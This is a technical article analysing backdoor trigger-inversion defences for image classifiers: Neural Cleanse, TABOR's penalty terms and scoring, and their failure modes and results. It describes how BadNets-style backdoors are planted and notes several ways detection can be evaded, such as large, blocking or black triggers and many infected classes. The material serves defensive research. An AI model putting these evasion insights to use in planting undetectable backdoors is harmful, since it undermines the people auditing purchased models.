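# Penalty terms in backdoor trigger inversion: TABOR and later loss designs

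## The Neural Cleanse objective and the wrong triggers it returns

A backdoor in an image classifier is a behaviour planted by an attacker. The model labels ordinary images correctly, but it outputs a target class chosen by the attacker whenever an image contains a particular change, called the trigger. The trigger is often a small patch, such as a sticky note on a stop sign that makes a driving system read the sign as a speed limit.

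To plant a backdoor with the BadNets attack, the attacker stamps a patch on some of the training images, relabels those images as the target class and trains the model as usual. Wang, Yao and colleagues reproduced the attack on four recognition tasks in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), using a white square that covered roughly 1% of the image. The attack success rate (ASR), meaning the share of clean images that the model assigns to the target class once the trigger is added, was above 97% on all four tasks. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 2.62 percentage points, so a buyer who tried the model on a normal test set would not notice the backdoor.

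The defender is the buyer, such as a government agency that purchases a trained model with no right to see the training set, an example from *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025). The agency can collect a small set of clean, correctly labelled images, but it has no image containing the trigger and doesn't know which class is the target or whether there is a backdoor. It therefore has to use the model to search for an image change that sends clean images to a given class, a method called trigger inversion. The managers and evaluators of TrojAI, a multi-year US intelligence research programme on backdoors, still call it "arguably the most successful approach" of the programme's competitive rounds in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026).

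### What the search minimizes

Neural Cleanse describes a trigger with two unknowns. The mask M says where and how strongly the trigger overwrites the image, and the pattern Δ says with what colours. Stamping the trigger on a clean image x gives

x′ = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ Δ

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. M holds one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel position, and the three colour channels share it. At 1 the pattern replaces the pixel. At 0 the pixel stays as it was, and at 0.3 the result is 70% original and 30% pattern. A real sticker corresponds to a mask of zeros and ones only. The values in between are there for the optimizer's sake, because gradient descent can adjust a soft mask a little at a time and cannot do that with an on/off one.

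For a candidate class t, the search then looks for the M and Δ that minimize

Σₓ ℓ(yₜ, f(x′)) + λ‖M‖₁

over the clean images x. Here f is the model and ℓ is the cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives class t a low probability. This part of the loss pushes towards a trigger that flips every image. The other part, ‖M‖₁, is the sum of all the mask's entries, and it makes big triggers costly. The weight λ sets the exchange rate between the two (Wang and colleagues move it during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images flip).

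The size term is the only penalty in the original objective, so the loss does not penalize the trigger's shape or position. Because ‖M‖₁ only sums the mask's values, a wide, faint mask can have as low a penalty as a small, solid one.

### The scan

Since the defender doesn't know the target class, the scan runs one search per class, each time treating that class as the target, and compares the sizes ‖M‖₁ of the resulting masks. Pushing every picture into an ordinary class takes a large change. For the real target class, the attacker has already built a shortcut, so the smallest mask that works can be no larger than the planted trigger. One unusually small mask among many large ones is the sign of a backdoor, and its class is the target.

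"Unusually small" needs a number, and Wang and colleagues use the anomaly index. Take the median of the mask sizes, then each size's distance from that median. The median of those distances is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. The index of class t is

|sizeₜ − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

with the constant 1.4826 there to put the MAD on the scale of a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. The scan flags a class if its index exceeds 2 and its mask lies on the small side. Suppose five classes give mask sizes 12, 60, 70, 75 and 80. The median is 70, the distances are 58, 10, 0, 5 and 10, and the MAD is therefore 10. The first class scores 58/14.826, about 3.9, and none of the others gets past 0.7.

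This worked well in the original experiments, where all six backdoored models had an index above 3 and their clean counterparts all stayed below 2. In a face recognizer with 1,283 classes, the scan also flagged 23 that were not backdoor targets, and it flagged one such class in another model. Wang and colleagues don't regard this as a problem, because those classes really are easier to attack and patching them reduces accuracy by less than 1%. That is reasonable if the model will be repaired anyway, but less reassuring to someone who has to decide whether a supplier planted a backdoor.

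The comparison assumes that the planted trigger is small compared with the change needed to reach an ordinary class. Wang and colleagues tested this on GTSRB, which contains 32×32 images of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They gradually enlarged the white square trigger, and beyond 14×14 pixels the target class's mask no longer stood out from those of the other classes.

### Why the search always returns something

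Ideally the search would find no trigger for a class with no backdoor, but it always returns one. *TABOR* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a proposed successor to Neural Cleanse, attributes this to the non-convexity of neural networks. The loss has many local minima, and gradient descent will settle into one of them, which explains why the search can stop at so many different answers. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives a simpler reason why a trigger that changes the model's classification exists even without a backdoor. If you replace 80% of any picture with a picture of class T, the model will very likely output T. The size penalty raises the loss for such a trigger but doesn't rule it out.

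Neural Cleanse can recover a highly effective trigger even from a clean model. Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP-Inspector*, ran it on versions of CLIP that had been adapted to new tasks by training a small add-on network. CLIP classifies images by matching them to class names. On a clean model, the recovered trigger had an ASR of 99.64% and a mask size of about 9,875. On four backdoored models, the ASR was no higher, between 99.3% and 99.5%, and mask sizes ranged from about 575 to 4,900. The ASR of a recovered trigger therefore doesn't indicate whether anyone planted it, and the verdict depends entirely on mask size. Across ten datasets, the scan found 4 of 40 target classes and flagged 140 clean ones. These totals are limited evidence of how well it detects patch triggers, because it searches for small patches and three of the four attacks in that test alter the entire image.

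Some of the triggers that inversion returns from a clean model are small. A natural trigger is a pattern that flips a model's output although nobody planted it, and it can be tiny. Liu and colleagues show a 25×25 patch with the eye and beak of a junco, a small songbird, that makes an untampered ImageNet classifier label 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) found a patch of roughly 22×22 pixels, 0.9% of the picture, that sends 93.82% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images to a single class in an ordinary downloaded network. The planted trigger they compared it with covers about 48×48 pixels. All 56 normally trained models in their study had at least one natural backdoor, counting those triggered by other kinds of image and text change as well as by patches.

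This is a problem for any test based on size. Liu and colleagues report that up to 40% of the 552 clean models in the second round of TrojAI had natural backdoors that were hard to tell from planted ones. In one of those models, two classes were blue octagonal signs that differed only in a small symbol at the centre, and the scanner found a patch resembling that symbol. Allowing for large planted triggers makes the problem worse. The planted polygons in that round ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels, and when Liu and colleagues let the ABS scanner look for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, it produced more than 400 false positives on the clean models.

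Whether a natural trigger counts as an error depends on the question being asked. Guo and colleagues want only triggers that somebody planted, and they argue that natural ones are less robust and have low success rates in real-world attacks. Tao and colleagues' patch seems to conflict with the claim about success rates, though they tested it on digital images, not physical stickers. Reese and colleagues disagree with Guo and colleagues, arguing that an attacker can exploit a natural trigger just as well and that the line between a flawed model and an attacked one is blurred. In the TABOR line of work, a "wrong" trigger is one that the attacker did not plant, though it may still be harmful.

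### A catalogue of wrong triggers

To see what the wrong answers look like, Guo and colleagues trained two traffic-sign classifiers, one clean and one backdoored, ran the search on both and sorted what came out. A trigger recovered from a clean model is, in their terms, a false alarm. An incorrect trigger comes from a backdoored model, and either it belongs to a class that was not the target, or it belongs to the target class but hardly overlaps the planted patch. They describe four faults:

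- Some masks are scattered, a spray of separate pixels across the picture.
- Some are overly large. These typically don't touch the place where the planted trigger sits.
- Some block the key object. The patch is dense and of a reasonable size, and would pass for a planted one, except that it lies on top of the traffic sign.
- Some overlay the planted trigger: they are in the right place but spill out beyond its edges.

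Two models are a thin basis for this taxonomy. When Guo, Wang and colleagues reworked the study as *Towards Inspecting and Eliminating Trojan Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), with classifiers from five datasets, they listed only two of the faults, overly large and overlaying. In both versions, their equation for the search also leaves out the λ‖M‖₁ term. If they ran it as written, large masks are to be expected, but the later version attributes the triggers to Neural Cleanse, so the omission may only be in the notation. "Blocking the key object" is a fault only if we assume that attackers put their triggers in a corner to avoid hiding the sign from people. If an attacker doesn't mind hiding the sign, a patch in the middle could be the correct result.

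Overlaying mostly distorts the restored trigger. The scan finds the right class, but the mask is bigger than it should be. The other three faults can make the verdict wrong, because the scan flags only small masks.

An overly large mask on a clean class raises no alarm, because clean classes normally produce large masks. But if the search returns one for the true target class, the target looks like every other class and the scan misses the backdoor. A patch that blocks the object is compact, so on a clean model it can easily be a small outlier that causes a false alarm. On a backdoored model, a few such patches on non-target classes lower the median mask size, so the real trigger no longer stands out. Scattered masks can cause either error, depending on their total number of pixels. In Yang and colleagues' account of the same two errors, a class with very distinctive features produces an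 extreme score on a clean model, causing a false positive, and its score on a backdoored model can rival the target's, causing a miss.

### Measuring how close the restored trigger is

Fidelity is how closely the recovered trigger matches the planted one. Guo and colleagues measure it on the masks alone. With M for the recovered mask and M* for the planted one:

precision = ‖M ⊙ M*‖₁ / ‖M‖₁

recall = ‖M ⊙ M*‖₁ / ‖M*‖₁

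F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the recovered mask that lies on the planted trigger. Recall is the share of the planted trigger that the recovered mask covers. F1 is their harmonic mean and is high only when both are high. For example, a typical overlaying trigger might be a solid 6×6-pixel mask that contains the planted 4×4 patch. The two overlap on 16 pixels, so precision is 16/36, or 0.44, recall is 16/16, or 1, and F1 is 0.62.

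These measures ignore Δ, so a mask in the right place with entirely wrong colours still scores 1. They also require the planted mask, which defenders don't have, so researchers can use them to evaluate a method in the laboratory, but defenders can't use them to judge a particular recovered trigger.

The 2019 TABOR experiments also show a fault that the catalogue lacks, which is that Neural Cleanse can recover too little of the planted trigger. On 20 backdoored ImageNet models, its precision was above 0.5 for 12 of them, but its recall never exceeded 0.135. The masks covered only a small part of the trigger, or covered it faintly. Wang and colleagues had seen the same tendency on a face recognizer, where the planted square had a size of 576 and the recovered mask had a size of only 171. Even if the whole mask lay inside the square, recall could be at most 0.30 and F1 at most 0.46. They explain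 that the size penalty removes every pixel the backdoor doesn't need, and that the model may never have learned the trigger's exact shape.

### Restoring the trigger and judging the model

Wang and colleagues separate detecting a backdoor, which means deciding whether the model has one and which class it targets, from identifying it, which means recovering the trigger itself. Their results include cases where detection succeeded but identification failed, and cases where the reverse happened.

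One of their models, Trojan Square, had a planted trigger of size 3,481. The search returned a mask of size 311 in a different part of the image, so the fidelity must have been close to zero, and yet the scan flagged the right class. The poor restoration mattered later. When Wang and colleagues used the recovered trigger to choose which neurons to remove, the ASR of the recovered trigger dropped to 10.1% and that of the real one stayed at 87.3%. (Retraining the model on correctly labelled images that carried the recovered trigger worked much better and brought the real trigger down to 3.7%, although retraining on clean images alone already got it to 10.9%.)

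Neural Cleanse also tested a traffic-sign model with separate backdoors planted in many classes. The search still recovered the right trigger for every infected class, but the outlier test failed when more than 8 of the 43 classes were infected, because small masks were no longer unusual.

Guo and colleagues grade detection results on four levels: the right class alone, the right class plus some innocent ones, a backdoor reported but for the wrong class, and outright failure. Across their 20 backdoored GTSRB models, Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in the model whose trigger it restored best, with an F1 of 0.671. It detected another backdoor whose trigger it restored with an F1 of 0.232. It is less clear how often Neural Cleanse misses such triggers, because Guo and colleagues report failures for white squares in the bottom right corner at every size from 6×6 to 14×14, while Wang and colleagues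 detected white squares up to 14×14 on the same dataset. Some of the gap may come from how each group ran the method.

The 2020 study tests the verdict separately from trigger restoration by keeping Neural Cleanse's triggers and changing only the score that the outlier test compares. The verdict was fully correct for 2 of 20 backdoored ImageNet models with the original score and for 15 with the new one. The triggers had an average F1 of 0.110.

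## TABOR's four penalties, term by term

TABOR keeps the Neural Cleanse search and adds four penalties to its loss, one for each fault in the catalogue. R₁ is for masks that are too large, R₂ for scattered ones, R₃ for patches that block the key object, and R₄ for masks that spill out beyond the planted trigger. In the 2019 preprint, Guo and colleagues minimize

Σₓ ℓ(yₜ, f(x′)) + R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + R₄

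over M and Δ, with

R₁ = λ₁ E(M) + λ₂ E(Δ′)

R₂ = λ₃ s(M) + λ₄ s(Δ′)

R₃ = λ₅ ℓ(y, f(x ⊙ (1 − M)))

R₄ = λ₆ ℓ(yₜ, f(M ⊙ Δ))

Here x′ is the stamped image, yₜ the candidate class and y the true class of x. Δ′ = (1 − M) ⊙ Δ is the part of the pattern that the mask leaves out of the stamped image. E measures size and s measures roughness. R₁ and R₂ depend only on the trigger, so they take almost no compute. R₃ and R₄ each require another pass through the model, R₃ on the image with the masked region removed and R₄ on the trigger alone. The six weights start small, and the search adjusts them as it runs.

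The preprint puts R₃ outside the sum over images, although R₃ is computed on an image. Anyone who reimplements the loss therefore has to decide whether to sum R₃ over the images or average it, and the choice changes what λ₅ means. Guo and colleagues minimize the loss by gradient descent, which uses the model's weights to compute the gradient, although they say that the user needs only the model's output probabilities. A user without the weights would have to estimate the gradient from a great many queries.

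### R₁: the size of the mask and the leftover colours

E is an elastic net, which Guo and colleagues define as the L1 norm plus the L2 norm:

E(v) = Σ|vᵢ| + √(Σvᵢ²)

Neural Cleanse already has the L1 norm of the mask, so the new parts are the L2 norm and everything to do with Δ′.

The L1 norm pushes every mask entry down equally hard, whether the entry is 0.9 or 0.01, and can therefore push it to zero. The L2 norm pushes each entry down in proportion to its value, so it has little effect on faint pixels. In the later, peer-reviewed version, Guo and colleagues say they chose the elastic net because it gives better sparsity than the L1 norm alone when the input has many dimensions. That is hard to reconcile with the gradient, because the zeros come from the L1 norm, while the L2 norm is smaller when the same total is spread over more pixels.

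TABOR also describes R₁ as a measure of how many entries of M and Δ′ are nonzero. This is true for a mask of zeros and ones but not for a soft mask, where a thousand entries of 0.01 add up to only 10.

The second half of R₁ is less obvious. Where the mask is 0, the pattern never reaches the stamped image, so nothing opposes the penalty and the unused colours fade to black. Where the mask is 1, Δ′ is zero. At a mask value of 0.3, Δ′ still contains 70% of the colour, and the search can reduce the cost in two ways: it can darken the colour or it can raise the mask. The second option works against the size penalty. For one pixel of brightness Δ in one colour channel, the two L1 parts together cost

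λ₁M + λ₂(1 − M)Δ

and the slope with respect to M is λ₁ − λ₂Δ. For the GTSRB traffic signs, Guo and colleagues list λ₁ = 10⁻⁶ and λ₂ = 10⁻⁵. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the slope is negative for every pixel brighter than 0.1, which means that this "size" penalty makes the mask grow there until it is solid or the colour has faded. For ImageNet they list 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵, and use a plain L1 norm on Δ′. With those weights the slope is always positive, and R₁ behaves as its name suggests.

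R₁ therefore assumes a small trigger, as Neural Cleanse does. The second half of R₁ also treats black as the absence of a pattern, which is a problem when the planted trigger is black.

### R₂: roughness

The roughness measure adds up squared differences between neighbouring pixels, across and down:

s(M) = Σ (Mᵢ,ⱼ − Mᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)² + Σ (Mᵢ,ⱼ − Mᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)²

For a mask of zeros and ones, this term counts the places where a pixel inside the mask borders one outside it, which gives the length of the mask's outline. The gradient pulls each pixel towards the average of its neighbours, so a lone "on" pixel in an empty area fades and a small gap in a solid patch fills in. The term relies on the assumption that the planted trigger is a single compact piece.

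The formula was used earlier for saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that a classifier relies on. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, find those parts by multiplying the image by a mask and observing how the classifier's output changes. A rough mask can itself act as an attack. One of their masks changed an image of a tabby cat almost too slightly to see, yet the classifier no longer recognized the cat. They penalize roughness to make such masks harder to find. Guo and colleagues cite this work and use the penalty for a similar reason, since they regard the scattered triggers as adversarial samples that the search should avoid.

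Because R₂ squares the differences, it also favours blurred edges. A mask that drops from 1 to 0 between two neighbouring pixels adds 1 to the penalty, while a drop in four equal steps adds 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. Real stickers have sharp edges, so here the penalty pushes the mask away from the planted trigger's shape.

### Three masks of equal size

Three example masks show how the two terms affect a mask. Each is 32×32, the image size used in GTSRB, and its entries sum to 36. The first is a solid 6×6 square away from the border. The second has 36 separate pixels, none touching each other or the border. The third has a value of 36/1,024, or about 0.035, at every pixel. The table also gives the square's values when it sits in a corner.

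| Mask | L1 norm | L2 norm | Roughness s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6 square, interior | 36 | 6 | 24 |
| 6×6 square, in a corner | 36 | 6 | 12 |
| 36 isolated pixels | 36 | 6 | 144 |
| Uniform, about 0.035 | 36 | 1.125 | 0 |

R₂ is 24 for the square, which has four sides of six pixels, and 144 for the 36 isolated pixels, each of which has four "off" neighbours. Neural Cleanse's size penalty is the same for all of these masks. R₂ is six times larger for the isolated pixels than for the square, and Guo and colleagues added it to make this distinction.

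But the uniform mask scores lower than the square on both of the new measures. Its L2 norm is less than a fifth of the square's, and its roughness is zero. (The usual textbook elastic net squares the L2 norm, which gives 36 for the square and about 1.3 for the uniform mask, so the order is the same.) The uniform mask covers the whole picture and moves each pixel by at most 9 of the 255 brightness levels. If so small a change can make the model misclassify the clean images, the mask penalties will steer the search towards the uniform mask and away from the planted square.

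The L2 norm and the roughness term favour faint masks, but the Δ′ half of R₁ penalizes them more heavily, at least when the pattern is bright. Suppose the pattern is white wherever the mask needs it and black elsewhere, and count one colour channel. The solid square leaves no colour over, so E(Δ′) is 0. The veil needs white everywhere but uses only 3.5% of it, so E(Δ′) is 988 + 31, or about 1,019. With the GTSRB weights, this adds about 0.01 to the veil's loss, while the two mask terms make its loss only about 0.000007 lower than the square's. The Δ′ term does not penalize a dark veil, because a black pattern leaves no colour over.

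The corner square has half the roughness of the interior one because two of its sides lie along the image border, where there are no neighbouring pixels to differ from. This by-product of the formula favours the place where Guo and colleagues expect triggers to be.

### R₃: the picture with a hole in it

To compute R₃, the search blacks out the masked region of a clean image and takes the model's loss against the image's true class. If the mask covers the middle of a traffic sign, the model can't recognize the sign, the loss is large, and the gradient lowers the mask on the pixels that the model needs. If the mask covers only sky, the model still recognizes the sign, and R₃ is close to zero with almost no gradient. Since Δ doesn't appear in R₃, the term can shrink or move the mask but has no effect on the colours. (Guo and colleagues write that the term minimizes the similarity between the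 prediction and the true class. The formula does the reverse, which is what their argument requires.)

The argument depends on the assumption that real triggers are in the corners of images, and Guo and colleagues limit TABOR to geometric shapes and common symbols placed there. A corner patch leaves the object visible, so the model should classify the image correctly once the patch is removed.

R₃ is more lenient than the assumption behind it, since the formula doesn't require the trigger to be in a corner. A sticky note on a stop sign covers part of the key object, but the model may still recognize the sign from the rest, in which case R₃ hardly penalizes the note. If the attacker's patch hides what the model needs to classify the image, R₃ pushes the search away from the real trigger.

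There is also a hidden step in the argument. It starts from the stamped image and removes the trigger, which gives

x′ ⊙ (1 − M) = (1 − M)² ⊙ x + M ⊙ (1 − M) ⊙ Δ

and this equals x ⊙ (1 − M), the picture in R₃, only if every mask entry is 0 or 1. At a mask value of 0.3, removing the trigger would leave 49% of the original pixel and 21% of the pattern. R₃ uses 70% of the original pixel and none of the pattern. For the faint veil in the example, the R₃ picture is just the photograph made 3.5% darker. Most models will classify that correctly, so R₃ doesn't penalize the veil either.

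The other assumption, that a blacked-out region is neutral, fails for convolutional networks. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16×16 patches of ImageNet pictures and found that the predictions of a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, drifted towards a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first, and by the time a quarter of the picture was black, they had little to do with what it showed. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of separate patches, can leave out the missing ones, and it kept its predictions much longer.

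R₃ can therefore be large because the model reacts to the hole itself, even if the hole covers nothing important. This may not matter much for a 6×6 patch that covers 3.5% of a traffic sign image, but the largest triggers in the TABOR experiments are 100×100 pixels on a 224×224 image, about 20% of the area. However, Jain and colleagues removed many small patches, and one solid block in a corner may well disturb a network less.

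R₃ may do little in practice anyway. Its listed weight is 10⁻⁶ on both datasets. A model that guesses at random among the 43 traffic sign classes has a cross-entropy of about 3.8, so at that weight even a mask that hides the sign completely adds only about 0.000004 to the loss. The *model_inspection* documentation for TrojanVision, an open-source library with its own implementation of TABOR, lists default weights that match the GTSRB values except that λ₅ is 0, so the library's TABOR runs without R₃ by default.

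### R₄: the trigger by itself

For the overlaying triggers, Guo and colleagues start from a three-step procedure. It stamps the recovered trigger on the test images, uses an explanation method to find the pixels that matter most for each stamped image's prediction, and keeps only the pixels that appear in most of the explanations. If the backdoor causes the misclassification, the remaining pixels should be the planted trigger.

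Running an explanation method on every image would be slow, so they turn the procedure into a penalty. An explanation of why the model assigns x to class y is a mask M₁ that minimizes

ℓ(y, f(x ⊙ M₁))

where each entry of M₁ is 0 or 1. Applied to a stamped image and the candidate class, the loss becomes

ℓ(yₜ, f(((1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ Δ) ⊙ M₁))

Now require the trigger to be its own explanation, so that M₁ = M. The picture that goes into the model is then

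M ⊙ (1 − M) ⊙ x + M² ⊙ Δ

If M contains only zeros and ones, M(1 − M) is 0 and M² is M. The term containing the photograph is then zero, which leaves M ⊙ Δ. This is the trigger on a black background, the input used in R₄.

Guo and colleagues justify the simplification by saying that the entries of both masks "are designed to be either 1 or 0". But the search uses the soft mask that Wang and colleagues introduced, whose values can fall between 0 and 1. At a mask value of 0.5, the unsimplified picture is 25% photograph and 25% pattern, while R₄ uses 50% pattern and no photograph. At the veil's mask value of 0.035, the unsimplified picture contains 27 times as much photograph as pattern, and R₄ still uses no photograph.

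R₄ equals the explanation loss only when the mask is binary. It may be the better of the two, because no part of the photograph can contribute to the prediction and the search runs the model on one picture instead of one per image. R₄ also penalizes faint masks more than any other term does. To keep it low, a pattern at 3.5% strength on black would have to make the model output the target class by itself. A random guess among 43 classes adds about 0.04 to the loss at the listed weight of 10⁻², hundreds of times what λ₁E(M) adds for the 6×6 square.

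The trouble is with the job that Guo and colleagues gave it. R₄ falls as the isolated trigger becomes more convincing, and superfluous pixels don't raise it unless they get in the way. Nothing in it makes the mask smaller. The explanation loss in the preprint has the same gap, since a mask of all ones keeps the whole image and therefore the whole prediction. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, which Guo and colleagues cite, look for the smallest region that preserves a prediction, and they put the size into the formula:

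λ‖m‖₁ − f_c(image under mask m)

where f_c is the model's score for the class. In TABOR the pressure to shed pixels has to come from R₁. R₄ can only make sure that the pixels that survive are enough to activate the backdoor.

R₄ also doesn't distinguish a planted trigger from real features of the target class. In an example from Dabkowski and Gal, a small region of a seal photograph, showing little more than the whiskers and part of the face, makes a classifier more than 90% sure of "seal". A recovered trigger that contained such features would have a low R₄ penalty in a clean model.

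The black background adds further problems. A convolutional network assigns an all-black picture to some class, and R₄ starts out low for that class before the search has found anything, which gives it an advantage when classes are compared. The optimizer can also exploit the unnatural input. Fong and Vedaldi searched for the smallest region whose removal would stop a network from recognizing a maypole. When they filled the removed region with a constant colour, the mask didn't cover the pole but put sharp artefacts into the sky, and the network's confidence fell from 0.957 to 0.000. To counter this, they shifted the mask by small random amounts, built it up from a low-resolution version and penalized roughness. Dabkowski and Gal varied the background at random, using a blurred copy of the picture half the time and a random colour with noise the other half. TABOR has the roughness penalty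 but always uses black, so a random background would be an obvious thing to try in R₃ and R₄.

Black triggers are the worst case for both terms. With Δ = 0, the stamped image is x ⊙ (1 − M), the same image used in R₃. The main loss is then lower when the model assigns this image to the target class, while R₃ is lower when the model assigns it to the true class. In R₄, the input is entirely black whatever the mask looks like. The squares that Guo and colleagues planted in their ImageNet models were black, yet they report that both TABOR and Neural Cleanse are fairly robust to the trigger's colour. Their preprocessing may subtract the average colour from each image, so that zero stands for a mid-tone. A trigger of that mid-tone would then have the same problem.

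All four terms closely resemble terms in Dabkowski and Gal's objective, which penalizes the mask's roughness and its average value, rewards a confident prediction from the kept region alone, and penalizes a confident prediction from the image with that region removed. Dabkowski and Gal use their objective to explain one prediction on a real photograph. In trigger inversion, the optimizer chooses the trigger's colours as well as the mask, so it has many more ways to satisfy the same terms.

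### What the 2020 version changed

When Guo and colleagues published the work at the IEEE International Conference on Data Mining (ICDM) in 2020, most of this objective had gone. The search now minimizes

Σₓ ℓ(yₜ, f(x′)) + λ₁ E(M) + λ₂ E(Δ′)

which is the original loss plus R₁. The roughness term and the blocking term are missing, as are the two faults they answered, and the paper doesn't comment on their removal. Its discussion still describes an objective built on the idea that a planted trigger should "neither be overly large nor block key objects", although no term in the new objective deals with blocking. The defence of that idea is a little different, too. A trigger that is very large or hides the object would be easy for a human reviewer or a separate model to spot in the inputs. Guo and colleagues admit that an attacker still has a reason to use one and could get past TABOR that way.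 They leave it to future work to test what each penalty contributes.

The overlay term survives as a pruning step after the search. The search has by then produced M and Δ, and the pruning step holds both fixed and looks for a new mask M̂ that minimizes

ℓ(yₜ, f(((1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ Δ) ⊙ M̂)) + λ E(M̂)

over the clean images. The restored trigger is M̂ ⊙ Δ.

This repairs two weaknesses of R₄. The formula keeps the full explanation loss and never sets the two masks equal, so it doesn't need M to be binary. It also has its own size penalty, which penalizes superfluous pixels. In the fidelity example, the overlaying trigger is a 6×6 mask around a planted 4×4 patch. If the 16 planted pixels are enough to produce the target class, the step can drop the other 20, raising precision from 0.44 to 1 with no loss of recall.

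Moving the step to the end also limits what it can do. R₄ could steer the search away from a bad solution while the search was still running, but the pruning step can only trim the final result. If that result is a patch in the wrong part of the image, pruning will shrink it without moving it. Pruning also doesn't help much when the mask covers too little of the planted trigger, because it can't add the missing pixels.

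Soft masks still cause an inconsistency because the formula for the restored trigger contains M̂ but not M. If M is 0.1 and M̂ is 1 at some pixel, the model received 90% photograph and 10% pattern there during pruning. The restored trigger has the pattern at full strength there, so it differs from the trigger that the pruning step tested. The formula also allows M̂ to extend outside the area that M covers, although the size penalty and the need to work on many images at once make M̂ unlikely to pick up much of the background.

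### Two scores for ranking the classes

Both versions keep the outlier test based on the median absolute deviation and replace the mask size with a new score. A low score is suspicious, as a small mask was before. The 2019 score puts the ideas behind the four penalties into one number:

A = log(‖F‖₁ / d²) + log(s(F) / (d(d − 1))) − log a_att − log a_crop − log a_exp

The image measures d×d pixels. F is a binary map with a 1 wherever M ⊙ Δ is above zero, so the first two terms measure the trigger's area and the roughness of its outline. In the other three terms, a_att is the recovered trigger's attack success rate, a_crop is the model's accuracy after TABOR cuts the trigger back out of the image, and a_exp is the model's accuracy on the important features alone. Because the terms are logarithms, the outlier test compares ratios, so halving the trigger's area lowers the score by the same amount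 whatever its original size.

With natural logarithms and perfect success rates, the interior 6×6 square from the example scores −7.07, the same square in a corner −7.76, and the 36 isolated pixels −5.28. If the interior square hid enough of the object to lower a_crop to 0.5, its score would rise to −6.38. This is the order Guo and colleagues want, but the uniform veil breaks it. F records only whether a pixel is above zero, so for any pattern without black pixels F is 1 everywhere, its outline has no length, and the score contains the logarithm of zero. Taken literally, this gives a trigger that covers the entire picture a score of minus infinity, the most suspicious possible. A soft mask whose entries get close to zero without reaching it has the same effect, so a working implementation needs a threshold above zero or a floor under the logarithm.

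Dabkowski and Gal use the same type of score for saliency maps, log(max(a, 0.05)) − log p, where a is the area of a rectangular crop as a share of the image and p is the model's probability for the right class on that crop. They added the 0.05 floor because the score becomes unstable for tiny areas. TABOR couldn't adopt the same floor because a 6×6 trigger covers less than 5% of a traffic sign image. a_exp poses a similar difficulty, because if the "important features" are M ⊙ Δ, as in R₄, there is only one picture to classify and a_exp is either 1 or 0.

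The 2020 score is shorter and uses the pruning step:

A = log((‖M‖₁ − ‖M̂‖₁) / d²) − log a_att

Guo and colleagues base the score on two observations. Planted triggers have a higher attack success rate than incorrect ones, and they shrink less in pruning. For a 32×32 image, the score is −3.94 if pruning shrinks the mask from 36 to 16 and the trigger flips the model's prediction on every image. The score is −1.77 if the mask shrinks from 200 to 60 and the trigger flips the prediction on 80% of images.

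The score no longer uses trigger size as a criterion. A mask that shrinks from 510 to 500 gets the same score as one that shrinks from 20 to 10 if their success rates are equal. Guo and colleagues consider this a strength because the score no longer relies on assumptions about the trigger's size, shape or position. It can therefore flag a large planted trigger that the old test would miss. Computing the score also requires M̂, so anyone applying it to Neural Cleanse triggers has to run the pruning step on them first.

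A compact natural trigger in which every pixel matters, like the bird's eye and beak that turn hummingbirds into juncos, could still score as low as a planted trigger, because pruning would barely shrink it. If pruning removes nothing, the score is again the logarithm of zero.

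## What TABOR's changes gained over Neural Cleanse

In the 2019 preprint, Guo and colleagues compared TABOR with Neural Cleanse on 40 backdoored models. Half of the models classify GTSRB traffic signs, and half sort ImageNet photographs into 50 classes. Each has one BadNets backdoor, triggered by either a plain square (in the top left or bottom right corner) or the Firefox logo (top right or bottom left). The triggers come in five sizes, from 6×6 to 14×14 pixels on the 32×32 traffic signs and from 20×20 to 100×100 on the 224×224 photographs.

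TABOR's evaluation used only one model for each combination of dataset, shape, corner and size, so a small difference on a single model could easily be chance. All the triggers are in corners, which matches TABOR's assumption about where triggers appear. The squares and the logos never share a corner, so if logos are harder to recover, the cause could be either their shape or their position.

### The restored triggers

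TABOR's trigger had a higher F1 than Neural Cleanse's on 37 of the 40 models, if a mask that misses the planted trigger entirely counts as zero. Averaging over the 20 models of each dataset gives:

| | Neural Cleanse | TABOR |
|---|---|---|
| GTSRB precision | 0.596 | 0.923 |
| GTSRB recall | 0.434 | 0.522 |
| GTSRB F1 | 0.447 | 0.638 |
| ImageNet precision | 0.557 | 0.816 |
| ImageNet recall | 0.045 | 0.329 |
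| ImageNet F1 | 0.110 as printed, 0.082 corrected | 0.424 |

On the traffic signs, most of the gain is in precision. For the 6×6 square in the bottom right corner, Neural Cleanse had a recall of 0.750 but a precision of 0.186. Its mask covered most of the square but was about four times too large, which is the overlaying fault from the catalogue. TABOR fixed the fault in this case, raising recall to 0.972, precision to 0.870, and F1 from 0.298 to 0.918.

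On ImageNet, the larger change is in recall, as Neural Cleanse's masks were too small rather than too large. Recall divided by precision gives the total value of the recovered mask as a fraction of the planted one's. For Neural Cleanse, this was between 4% and 18%, excluding three masks that didn't overlap the planted trigger at all. TABOR's masks were larger in all 17 remaining cases. For the 60×60 square in the top left corner, the mask's total was about 230 with Neural Cleanse and about 3,365 with TABOR, compared with 3,600 for the planted trigger, and F1 rose from 0.080 to 0.963.

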